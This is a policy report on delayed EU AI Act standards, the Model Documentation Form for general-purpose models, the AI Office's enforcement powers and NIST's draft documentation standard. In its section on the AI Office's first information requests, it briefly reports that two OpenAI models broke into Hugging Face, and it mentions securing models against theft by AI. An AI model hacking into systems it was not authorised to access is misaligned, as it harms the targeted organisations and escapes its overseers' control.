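*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures that the two bodies' technical boards adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. If a draft passed the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the Formal Vote and leave any comments for the next version of the standard. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, which was already later than the Commission's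 new deadline.

ETUC's newsletter for December 2025 shows how uneven the progress was:

| Draft standard | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | In public enquiry until 22 January 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry expected on 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry expected on 11 February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Editorial team restarted; enquiry planned by February 2026 |
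| Risk management | Committee working through more than 400 requests for reconsideration |
| Cybersecurity | Full redraft under way after a review by the Commission |
| Datasets | No complete working draft; more contributions needed |
| Bias | No complete working draft |

The dataset standard is the closest of these to a standard for documenting training data, but it was among the least advanced. It would define ways to measure qualities such as completeness and representativeness. JTC 21 was also preparing a technical report on the structure and likely content of the standards, partly to give companies something to work from if the standards were late.

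According to Digital Policy Alert, EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it in October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. There was no sign of a second citation by early December, so only one of the ten areas in the request has a harmonised standard. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits the consumer organisation ANEC with pressing for clear requirements from the start.

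By then, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), informally called the AI Omnibus, had postponed most of the high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules would have applied. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. In the recitals, the legislators attribute the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The citation of EN 18286 therefore gives companies a presumption of conformity with duties that will not apply until at least December 2027.

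### Why general-purpose models have no harmonised standard

JTC 21's programme does not cover the separate duties of providers of general-purpose models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for those duties. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying this work until it has tested the Code of Practice.

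The AI Omnibus requires the Commission to make a new request to the standards bodies without undue delay, but this request concerns companies that must meet both the high-risk rules and other EU product laws. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a formal legal decision. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that this approval was not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

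There is a good case for testing the Code first, because the Commission can learn which questions providers can answer and which answers help its staff before a committee turns any of those questions into a standard. A code is also easier to replace than a standard. EN 18286 took about three years and five months from request to citation. At that pace, a request sent in January 2027 would produce a cited standard in mid-2030, when developers may be training and releasing models quite differently.

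Waiting also has drawbacks. Providers that follow the Code have less legal certainty than a harmonised standard would give them, and those that reject it have no agreed alternative. The Commission also has a great deal of control, because it organised the drafting of the Code, assesses whether the Code is adequate and enforces the duties the Code covers. Developing a standard would at least add a second opinion from national standards bodies and their experts.

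A committee could start with a technical specification rather than a full standard. The specification could cover the facts in a model's documentation, such as dates, quantities and version numbers, while the Commission continues testing the rest of the Code. NIST takes another shortcut by writing a preliminary text, or "zero draft", before a standards committee takes over.

### Too early or too late

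The usual argument against early standards is that they lock in weak methods. Companies build their software, contracts and staff training around a standard, which gives them a reason to defend it. The presumption of conformity adds a legal obstacle. If JTC 21 chose a poor measure of accuracy, a company could pass using that measure, and the authorities would have to show what was wrong.

Under EU law, a member state or the European Parliament can object to a cited standard that proves flawed, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. But someone has to notice the flaw and assemble a case, and companies will meanwhile have relied on the standard. Provisional documents are a better safeguard because they lapse unless the committee acts. A committee can also require developers to record which method they used, instead of choosing one method for everyone. This requirement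 remains useful when the methods change.

Late standards can also delay the law's protections, as happened with the high-risk rules. Although standards are voluntary, legislators postponed the rules because they thought compliance without standards or other guidance would cost too much. A job applicant whom an AI system rejects unfairly will now wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. The Commission had proposed tying the starting date to the availability of standards and other support, so the committee's progress would have directly affected when the rules applied, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates.

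The shortcuts of October 2025 were meant to avoid further delay, and they probably made the process less thorough. CEN and CENELEC point out that each draft still goes to the working groups and to a public enquiry, where anyone in a member country can comment. But a comment matters less if the committee can publish first and deal with it in the next version. ISO lets committees skip the final vote when a draft needs no technical changes, whereas the European measure allows committees to do so even when comments are unresolved.

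The AI Act also lets the European Commission write the rules itself, by adopting "common specifications", if standards are missing or inadequate. These also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do this for the high-risk rules, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards were not good enough.

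In October 2026 the European Commission proposed changes to the whole European standards system. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, set clearer deadlines and clarify when it can use common specifications. It also wants to let companies use interim outputs to support claims of conformity. If legislators agree, unfinished or provisional texts could gain some of the legal value that only full standards have now.

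### Who sits on the committee

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how Europe makes its AI standards. It argued that a few large technology companies dominated the work and that outsiders could not see who was taking part. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

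The Commission replied that it had no official figures on whom the members of JTC 21 represent. It cited a survey that the committee's inclusiveness task group had launched in March 2025. In the survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the charge that industry dominates. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the members' list there shows only which national body appointed each expert. An "independent" could be a retired engineer or a consultant whose main client is an AI company, which is why the complainants asked about clients.

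A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. A large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years and submit detailed wording, while a charity's representative may have to follow several committees. The Commission acknowledges that the organisations it funds to represent wider interests struggle with the long procedures and the cost of taking part.

It spends a fair amount on reducing this gap. Average annual EU funding for work on all kinds of standards, not only AI, is:

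| Organisation | Represents | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

Some of these organisations have real influence in JTC 21. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly observes. All four can argue for changes, but only the national bodies can vote.

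The Commission also defends the role of industry on the grounds that writing technical specifications takes people who build AI systems, and that companies are the main users of the result. The complainants had suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest in a standards committee, but the committee could still disclose them, for example by publishing the employer of an engineer who drafts a clause.

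The secrecy comes partly from the standards bodies' own rules. Working documents should stay within the participating organisations, and the code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who else was present and whom they work for. CEN and CENELEC say they have done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website and a regular newsletter. These describe the progress of each draft but not who proposed or opposed a clause.

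### Technical choices and questions of rights

Some choices in an AI standard look technical but determine how the law treats people. Suppose a hiring system assesses 100 men and 100 women, of whom 40 men and 20 women are qualified. If it selects exactly those 60 people, it makes no errors but accepts men at twice the rate of women. The system would fail a bias standard that requires equal selection rates but pass one that requires equal error rates. Assessors could apply either rule consistently, but choosing between them is a question about equality that many people would expect a parliament or a court to answer.

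Harmonised standards have a stronger legal status than other standards. In a 2016 case about building materials, the EU's Court of Justice held that they form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their preparation closely. In March 2024, the Court ruled that the public interest in free access to the law can require the Commission to disclose them. The complainants concluded that the drafting should be open as well.

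The Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal, so neither the draft nor the minutes of meetings about it are part of the law. It added that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. In a letter of April 2026, published with the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. If an explanation of a choice becomes available only after the choice is law, the public can do little with it.

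The Commission does have some control over the content. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without a vote. Its own staff review the AI standards, a job often done by outside consultants, and at the Copenhagen meeting it promised to complete these reviews before each public enquiry. Reviewers check whether a standard fits the law, leaves no room for arbitrary choices and contains reproducible tests. However, the Commission says it cannot interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. Both bias rules in the hiring example could pass such a review if the law does not specify a measure of bias.

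Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. The finding does not settle whether private committees should make choices of this kind.

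A documentation standard can leave more of these choices to public authorities. It could require the provider of the hiring system to report selection rates and error rates for men and women, without deciding which difference is unlawful. A regulator or court could then apply the law to the figures. The committee would still have some power over rights, because it decides which groups and measures the provider must report, and people may find it hard to challenge a difference that nobody had to record.

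## European documentation duties for general-purpose models

The European Union requires providers to document general-purpose AI models, although there is no harmonised standard for doing so. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text of the main article as amended up to July 2026. Two of its duties concern model documentation:

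- Under point (a), the provider draws up technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation. The AI Office and national authorities can request it.
- Under point (b), the provider gives information to downstream providers, which are companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems. They need enough to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to meet their own duties under the Act.

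Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

Two annexes set the minimum contents of the documentation. *Annex XI*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires the documentation for authorities to cover the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence. It also requires details of the design choices, data, computing power used in training and energy consumption. All of this applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so the provider of a small model can argue for writing less. Providers of models with systemic risk must add their evaluation methods and results, a description of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and the system architecture. Signatories of the Code of Practice cover these additions in their safety and security reports.

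The list for downstream providers, in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, is shorter and more practical. It includes software versions and maximum input size, but not compute, energy or training methods.

Open-source models are exempt from both duties if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes the parameters together with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. Models with systemic risk do not qualify. The exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the training summary. A company that builds on an exempt model can inspect every parameter, but it has no right under these provisions to learn how the provider filtered the data.

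### The Model Documentation Form

The annexes list topics without fixing units, rounding or length. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) fills part of this gap with a form that gathers everything from both annexes that applies to all providers. Signatories can use another format, but they have to record at least the same information when they place a model on the market.

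The *Model Documentation Form* marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The provider gives downstream providers their items without waiting for a request, whereas authorities have to ask:

| Group | Downstream providers receive unasked | Only authorities can obtain, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Provider, model name and versions, release dates, models it builds on | Evidence that the model is authentic |
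| Architecture | General type, kinds of input and output and their maximum size, range of parameters | Design choices, number of parameters |
| Distribution | Ways to obtain the model, type of licence, other material such as code | Level of access through each channel, the licence itself |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable systems, hardware and software needed | Nothing further |
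| Training process | Nothing | Stages, methods and reasons for the main choices |
| Data | Types, categories of source, cleaning and filtering | Quantity, scope, selection, measures against unsuitable data and bias |
| Compute | Nothing | Training time, number of operations, method of calculation |
| Energy | Nothing | Energy used in training, compute needed to run the model, methods |

Authorities can also request most of the items in the middle column, though national authorities must do so through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only items strictly necessary at the time. The AI Office therefore does not automatically hold a completed form for every model.

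The identity fields tie the document to a particular model. For a downloadable model, the provider can supply a secure hash, a short code that is calculated from the model's files and changes if anyone alters them. An assessor with the files can repeat the calculation. If customers reach the model only over the internet, the provider can give the address instead, but this is much weaker evidence because the provider could change the model at that address.

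A provider that has modified someone else's general-purpose model also names the original. An earlier version of the Form, in Oliver and Bommasani's section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), called for a copy of the original model's documentation, a link to it, or a note that it was inaccessible. In the final Form, the provider gives only the name. Since a company that fine-tunes a model documents only its own changes, an assessor who wants the whole history must find the earlier documentation separately.

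The Form recommends describing the architecture in 20 words, and its example is just "a transformer architecture". Only the AI Office can obtain the exact number of parameters. Everyone else gets one of eight ranges, such as 100 to 500 billion. That is a lenient reading of the Act, because Annex XII lists the number of parameters among the information downstream providers must receive.

The distribution fields show whether customers can download a model's parameters or only send it questions. Under "use", the provider can describe either the uses it intends or those it prohibits. A provider that lists only prohibited uses may tell a hospital supplier not to use the model for surveillance, without saying whether the model summarises medical notes well.

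In the two fields on the training process, the provider describes what it did (400 words recommended) and why (200 words recommended). There are more fields on data, where the provider ticks the categories of source it used, including web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data and synthetic (model-generated) data. It does not have to give their proportions, so a model trained almost entirely on licensed books could have the same boxes ticked as one trained almost entirely on web pages.

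The Form has no field for test results or known limitations, although Article 53 mentions both. Providers of models with systemic risk report evaluations elsewhere, but the provider of a smaller model could complete every field without giving any test scores. A downstream provider has to ask for them. For example, if a company developing a hiring tool asks how well the model processes Polish text, and needs the answer to understand the model's limitations for that purpose, a signatory must reply within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. The signatory can still protect trade secrets, and the two companies may disagree about what information the downstream company needs.

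The recommended lengths for the free-text fields total about 3,000 words, of which about 1,100 go to downstream providers. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation, but this chapter requires them to publicly disclose only contact information for requests.

### Updates and old versions

Signatories update the documentation when relevant information changes, including when they release a new version of the same model. The Form records a version number and the date of the last update, so an assessor can tell when a provider last revised the document. However, the Code sets no deadline for updates and does not define a relevant change, so the assessor may have to judge whether an update was late.

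Providers keep old versions of the document until ten years after the model went on the market. The third draft counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal. For a model released in March 2026 and withdrawn in March 2031, the period now ends in 2036 instead of 2041. The final rule is easier to apply because everyone knows the release date, but it shortens the retention period for models that stay on the market for a long time. If the provider replaced a version in January 2036, it could delete the old one two months later.

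Signatories also commit to controlling the quality and integrity of the documentation and protecting it from unintended alterations. The Code encourages them to follow established technical standards for this but doesn't name any. A committee could make the commitment much more testable by requiring, for instance, a log of who changed each field and when.

### Which fields assessors can test

The Form mixes numbers, fixed choices and free text. Twelve of its fields show how much the format matters:

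| Field | What the provider enters | What assessors could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| **Numbers** | | |
| Parameters | Total, to two significant figures | Very little |
| Quantity of data | Total, to two significant figures, and the unit | Whether to count repeated data |
| Training compute | Operations, to two significant figures, and the method | Whether the method is sound |
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures, and the method | Whether to include cooling |
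| Compute to run the model | Operations for a stated task on stated hardware | Whether the task is typical |
| **Fixed choices** | | |
| Type of data | Text, images, audio, video or other | Whether a trace of one type counts |
| Source of data | Categories that the AI Office defines | Borderline sources |
| Training time, for national authorities | One of four ranges, and the period measured | Whether the period is the right one |
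| **Free text** | | |
| Intended uses | About 200 words | Whether important uses are missing |
| Reasons for design choices | About 200 words | Whether the reasons are adequate |
| Cleaning and filtering of data | About 300 words | How much detail is enough |
| Measures against unsuitable data | About 400 words on any methods used | Whether the methods worked |

The Form's numerical entries are the easiest to test, because an assessor with the provider's logs can recalculate them. But the Form sets no tolerance, so assessors could disagree about whether to accept an entry of 6.2 when the recalculated value is 6.5.

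Fixed-choice fields usually produce agreement but convey little. Free-text fields could tell a reader much more, but they produce less agreement. Their lengths are only recommended, and several fields call for a description of methods "if any". A provider that did nothing to detect illegal material in its training data can therefore complete the field by truthfully writing "none". That answer is still useful to a regulator because it shows that the provider did not overlook the question.

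### Estimating compute and energy

Suppose an imaginary provider trains a model with 80 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens, using each token once. By the usual rule of thumb, the compute is

C ≈ 6 × (8.0 × 10¹⁰) × (1.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The provider records training compute of 6.2 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations for the AI Office and describes how it was calculated. National authorities receive the figure only "up to its order of magnitude", which has two common meanings. The provider could keep the power of ten and report 10²⁴, or round to the nearest power of ten and report 10²⁵, the threshold for systemic risk. One worked example in the Form would remove the ambiguity.

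Energy takes a few more steps. The Form and Annex XI both let a provider that does not know its energy consumption estimate it from the computing resources. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that on average. The training then takes

(6.24 × 10²⁴) / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 4.3 million chip-hours

If each chip draws 0.7 kilowatts, the total is about 3.0 × 10³ MWh. If power and cooling for the servers bring the draw to 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the total is 5.6 × 10³ MWh. Both estimates have two significant figures and a documented method, and both fit the Form, which does not specify what to include. The total also depends on the assumed chip speed. At 35% of maximum speed, the lower estimate would be 3.5 × 10³ MWh.

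Two significant figures therefore suggest more precision than the estimate has. Comparing two models requires reading the descriptions of the methods, for which the Form recommends 100 words, and may require adjusting the figures. The Act lets the Commission adopt measurement methods through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation, so that documentation becomes "comparable and verifiable". Unless such an act applies, each provider chooses its own method.

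A provider that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used. If it cannot make an estimate because a supplier withheld critical information, it can enter "N/A" and state what kind of information is missing. An assessor should treat this entry with some suspicion when the provider has reported its chip-days in another field, because they are most of the information required for an estimate.

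The AI Office can also check the fields against one another. In this example, it can recalculate the compute from the number of parameters and the quantity of data, and notice if the provider entered 2.0 × 10²⁴. A discrepancy would not prove an error, since a provider that trained on the same data twice would have used about twice as much compute. National authorities can check much less, because they would know only that the model has 50 to 100 billion parameters and that the data came to about 1 × 10¹³ tokens, which is consistent with anything from roughly 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

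### Why the Code has no performance indicators

Earlier drafts of the Code were meant to have a more explicit way of measuring compliance. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) had three levels. Commitments stated general aims, measures explained how to pursue them, and key performance indicators tracked whether the company had carried out the measures. The drafters called the indicators preliminary. Some were quantitative and others qualitative, and many were missing because the drafters had not had enough time to write them.

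The chairs removed the key performance indicators (KPIs) in March 2025. They say in the opening pages of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) that they "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead and that nobody should expect KPIs in the final Code. They give no specific reason for the removal, but their stated priorities for the draft included simplifying the Code and streamlining its structure. Both drafts also warn against unnecessary proxy metrics, which a company can satisfy without achieving the goal they stand in for.

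*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for more streamlined indicators that focused on outcomes. It opposed a commitment to spend a set percentage of engineering hours on certain safety work, on the grounds that this would lock in current methods and discourage automation. It also objected to detailed documentation that could reveal trade secrets, and noted that there was no standard way to report the compute needed to run a model.

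The objection to counting hours is a good one, because a company could meet the target with a large team doing useless work, and an assessor would have to pass the company. The complaint about missing methods is weaker, because a provider can explain how it obtained a figure before everyone agrees on the best method. The final Form kept the field and calls for this explanation.

Reactions to the third draft were divided. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another industry paper, welcomed a transparency section closer to the Act but still found other parts too complex and inflexible. The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* warned that regulatory overreach could put signatories at a disadvantage. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, complained that the new text dramatically limited transparency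 and required providers to disclose only contact details. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, said the draft worsened its concerns about copyright transparency.

These critics were right that the public would learn little from the documentation. But losing the performance indicators probably harmed model documentation less than it harmed the rest of the Code, because the same draft introduced the Model Documentation Form. A form field that requires a number to two significant figures is at least as easy to check as most performance indicators. For copyright, Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* notes that the drafters moved some indicators into the text of the measures.

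### The AI Office's powers

For the first year, the AI Office could discuss the duties with providers but not enforce them. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the duties, request documents and require providers to reduce risks. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €200 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €6 million, while one with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

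The power to request information matters most for documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request can cover the documents that Article 53 requires and any further information needed to assess compliance. It must specify what the provider has to supply and by when, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write. Because a misleading answer can lead to a fine, the Form has some force that voluntary model cards lack.

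The AI Office can also check a provider's documentation by evaluating the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation, in effect since 10 August 2026, that covers the technical means of access to a model and the appointment of independent experts. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that a draft of the rules extended to source code, parameters and the computers that host the model. If the AI Office had the parameters, it could count them and compare the total with the Form. It could not determine the training compute or energy consumption from them, so those entries still depend on the provider's records.

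*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart a five-year limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years. If a provider broke the rules in a model's eighth year on the market, the AI Office could still be investigating after the retention rule allowed the provider to delete the old documentation.

In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it still prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and the provider discuss problems and possible improvements. It also says the AI Office has established the structures and skills it needs, but doesn't say how many staff the office has. Checking forms against logs takes far more work than reading them, so without that number it is hard to judge how many the office could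 check. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and outside experts can add some capacity.

It can now also get information from the public through a complaint tool, from whistleblowers through a confidential tool, and from downstream providers through a separate channel. The channel for downstream providers could be especially useful, because they are supposed to receive documentation without asking and will notice if it never arrives.

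### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from large AI companies. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, then complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

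Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain:

- how they protect a model, including the buildings and computers that hold it, from theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give external evaluators;
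- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name any recipients. The Commission did not send the safety questions to every provider of advanced models, because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

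Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) that the "Simple request for information" was less simple than its title suggests. He infers that the AI Office expects providers to have used the first year to work out whether their models fall under the rules, draft the documentation, appoint a representative, and either sign the Code or find another way to comply.

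Virkkunen's account of the requests concentrates on security, outside evaluation and copyright, and does not mention the Model Documentation Form. It therefore provides little evidence about how well the Form works in an investigation, for example whether two officials would accept the same description of data filtering. The focus is understandable after a series of hacking incidents, and because it is easy to check whether a company has published a summary.

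The companies have a legal duty to answer. If one does not, the Commission can send a second request and can then fine the company just for not answering. Virkkunen said that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). By early December there was no public sign of a fine, a formal finding or any other outcome. Three months is short for an investigation of this kind, so the lack of a public outcome is little indication of whether the answers were satisfactory.

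### Providers that did not sign the Code

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not among them. xAI, which signed only one chapter, must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

A provider that does not sign the Code of Practice has the same duties under Article 53 as one that does, but it has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. The Act does not define "adequate". The provider could still complete the Model Documentation Form. It could also design its own document, but it would have to show that the document covers Annexes XI and XII and might need to defend every difference from the Form.

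The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and a signatory that fills in the Form with false figures still breaks the Act. Signatories get a known list of fields and, according to the Commission, less paperwork and uncertainty. They also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a sensible body to decide what "order of magnitude" means and whether energy figures include cooling. If it published its answers, non-signatories could use them too, and a standards committee could later start from tested wording.

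## The American draft standard for dataset and model documentation

NIST, the US standards agency, is drafting a voluntary standard for documenting AI datasets and models of any kind, from small forecasting models to large language models. The draft covers documents that developers publish, whereas the European Model Documentation Form collects information mainly for authorities and business customers.

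### From an outline to a draft

In March 2025 NIST started a pilot project to write "zero drafts", preliminary standards that it prepares with public input and then passes to a standards committee. Participants in its consultations had said they needed AI standards quickly and that the work needed a wider range of expertise. Consulting more people usually takes longer, but NIST hopes to save time later by giving the committee a nearly complete text.

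Dunietz explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that NIST offered four topics and took up two: the testing of AI systems and the public documentation of datasets and models. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) set out a plan for the documentation standard, and the agency took comments on it until 17 October 2025.

The full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), followed in July 2026 and turned the outline into templates with rules for claiming conformity. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes it as the project's first full draft. Comments closed on 16 September 2026. NIST had said the next revision might be the last, but by early December there was no public sign of one.

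When the text is final, NIST will submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international subcommittee for AI standards. INCITS/AI would have to propose it as a new project, and SC 42 would have to accept it, before the usual drafting and voting could begin. NIST would then be one of many contributors.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2025) gives 24 to 36 months as the normal time to develop an ISO/IEC standard. If NIST hands over its text in January 2027 and SC 42 takes that long, the standard will appear between January 2029 and January 2030, almost four to five years after the project began. The zero draft will therefore save time only if it makes the committee stage much shorter than usual.

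Terminology may also cause a delay. In November, NIST (2026) announced a draft on attacks against AI, which the draft calls "Super Intelligence (SI)". The documentation draft takes its definitions of "AI system" and "AI model" from an ISO/IEC standard, so if its final version switches to "SI", SC 42 will probably have to change it back.

### What makes a record conformant

The draft uses "shall" and "should" in the ISO/IEC sense. The foreword adds that "shall" has no regulatory force and only determines whether a developer's claim of conformity is valid.

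A record conforms to the base templates if it follows three rules:

- Every required field contains information.
- Every other field that the developer includes contains information that fits the field's description, and nothing irrelevant.
- Any information that fits the description of a field appears in that field, or the field refers to it.

Developers should fill in recommended fields in most circumstances, but a record without them still conforms. Developers are not specifically expected to fill in optional fields, and they can add fields of their own.

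The third rule is useful because it makes facts easy to find. A developer that mentions on page 40 of a technical report that it removed medical pages from the training data would also have to state this under training, or refer to that page there. The second rule has the odd effect that a developer breaks it by adding a sentence of advertising to an optional field on intended use, but not by leaving the field out.

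None of the rules explicitly requires the information to be true. The draft's guidance is that documents "should" contain factual, evidence-based information, which is only a recommendation. An assessor could argue that the second rule implies accuracy, since a false date is not the release date that the field describes. The developer could reply that the drafters would not have recommended accuracy separately if they had already required it. Adding a sentence stating that the information "shall" be accurate would resolve this.

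The draft also recommends that developers record information throughout a project instead of at the end, spread the work over several people, and appoint someone to coordinate it. Conformity, however, depends only on the finished document. Unlike an auditor applying the aviation standard DO-178C, an assessor therefore has no basis for asking how a developer arrived at an entry.

### Base templates and profiles

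The base template for datasets has seven main fields and the one for models has eight. To make a stricter version, anyone can write a profile, a document that adapts a template to a particular use, type of model, level of risk or region. NIST includes a default profile for datasets and another for models. The designations of the main fields are:

| Main field | Dataset: base | Dataset: default profile | Model: base | Model: default profile |
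|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying information | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Conditionally recommended | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights | Optional | Conditionally required | Optional | Conditionally required |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | Required | – | – |
| Design | – | – | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | – | – | Optional | Recommended |
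| Evaluation | Optional | Conditionally required | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Conditionally recommended | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

Both base templates require only enough information to identify the dataset or model. For example, an imaginary model's record could consist only of "Harbour-2, the language model that Harbour AI released on 3 March 2026" and would probably conform, even though it contains nothing about training, tests or suitable uses.

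A profile can add main fields, divide a field into subfields, or set conditions. It can also make an optional field recommended or required, but it cannot make a required field optional or otherwise contradict the template. Amironesei and Dunietz expect, for example, that a profile for medical datasets would require a privacy policy, while one for images of stars would leave it optional. A European profile could require the information that the AI Act's annexes list.

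The ban on loosening applies only to the base template. Another profile can be much weaker than NIST's default profile, as long as it still requires identifying information. A company that claims conformity must state whether it conforms to the base template or to a particular profile. Buyers should look for that statement, because a company that says only that it "conforms to the standard" could have published little more than a name.

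### What the default profiles require

The default profiles divide the main fields into many subfields. Counting all of them, including subfields within subfields, gives:

| Designation | Dataset profile | Model profile |
|---|---|---|
| Required | 2 | 2 |
| Conditionally required | 11 | 5 |
| Recommended | 11 | 11 |
| Conditionally recommended | 14 | 17 |
| Optional | 26 | 28 |
| Total | 64 | 63 |

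In both profiles, the two subfields that every developer has to complete are a short description and a version number for the document itself.

Most of the conditions in the model profile concern administrative facts. If outsiders can use the model under specific terms, the developer has to give the licence and any attributions those terms require. It also has to give the model's planned withdrawal date, if it has set one. Reporting evaluations is optional, but a developer that reports separate evaluations for several tasks has to state which task each group of results covers.

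The draft standard recommends including the training field, but describing how the developer trained the model is optional even when that field is included. The model's architecture, the models it came from and evaluations by outsiders are also optional. The draft recommends documenting test results, the datasets used in training and the arrangements for monitoring the model after release.

The profile for datasets is stricter than the one for models in several places, for no obvious reason. Developers must include a risk analysis if people have publicly documented harm and traced it to the dataset or a similar one, but the analysis is only recommended if the harm was traced to a model. The release date is required for a dataset that outsiders can obtain, but only recommended for a model. Models arguably need more scrutiny than datasets, because people use them directly.

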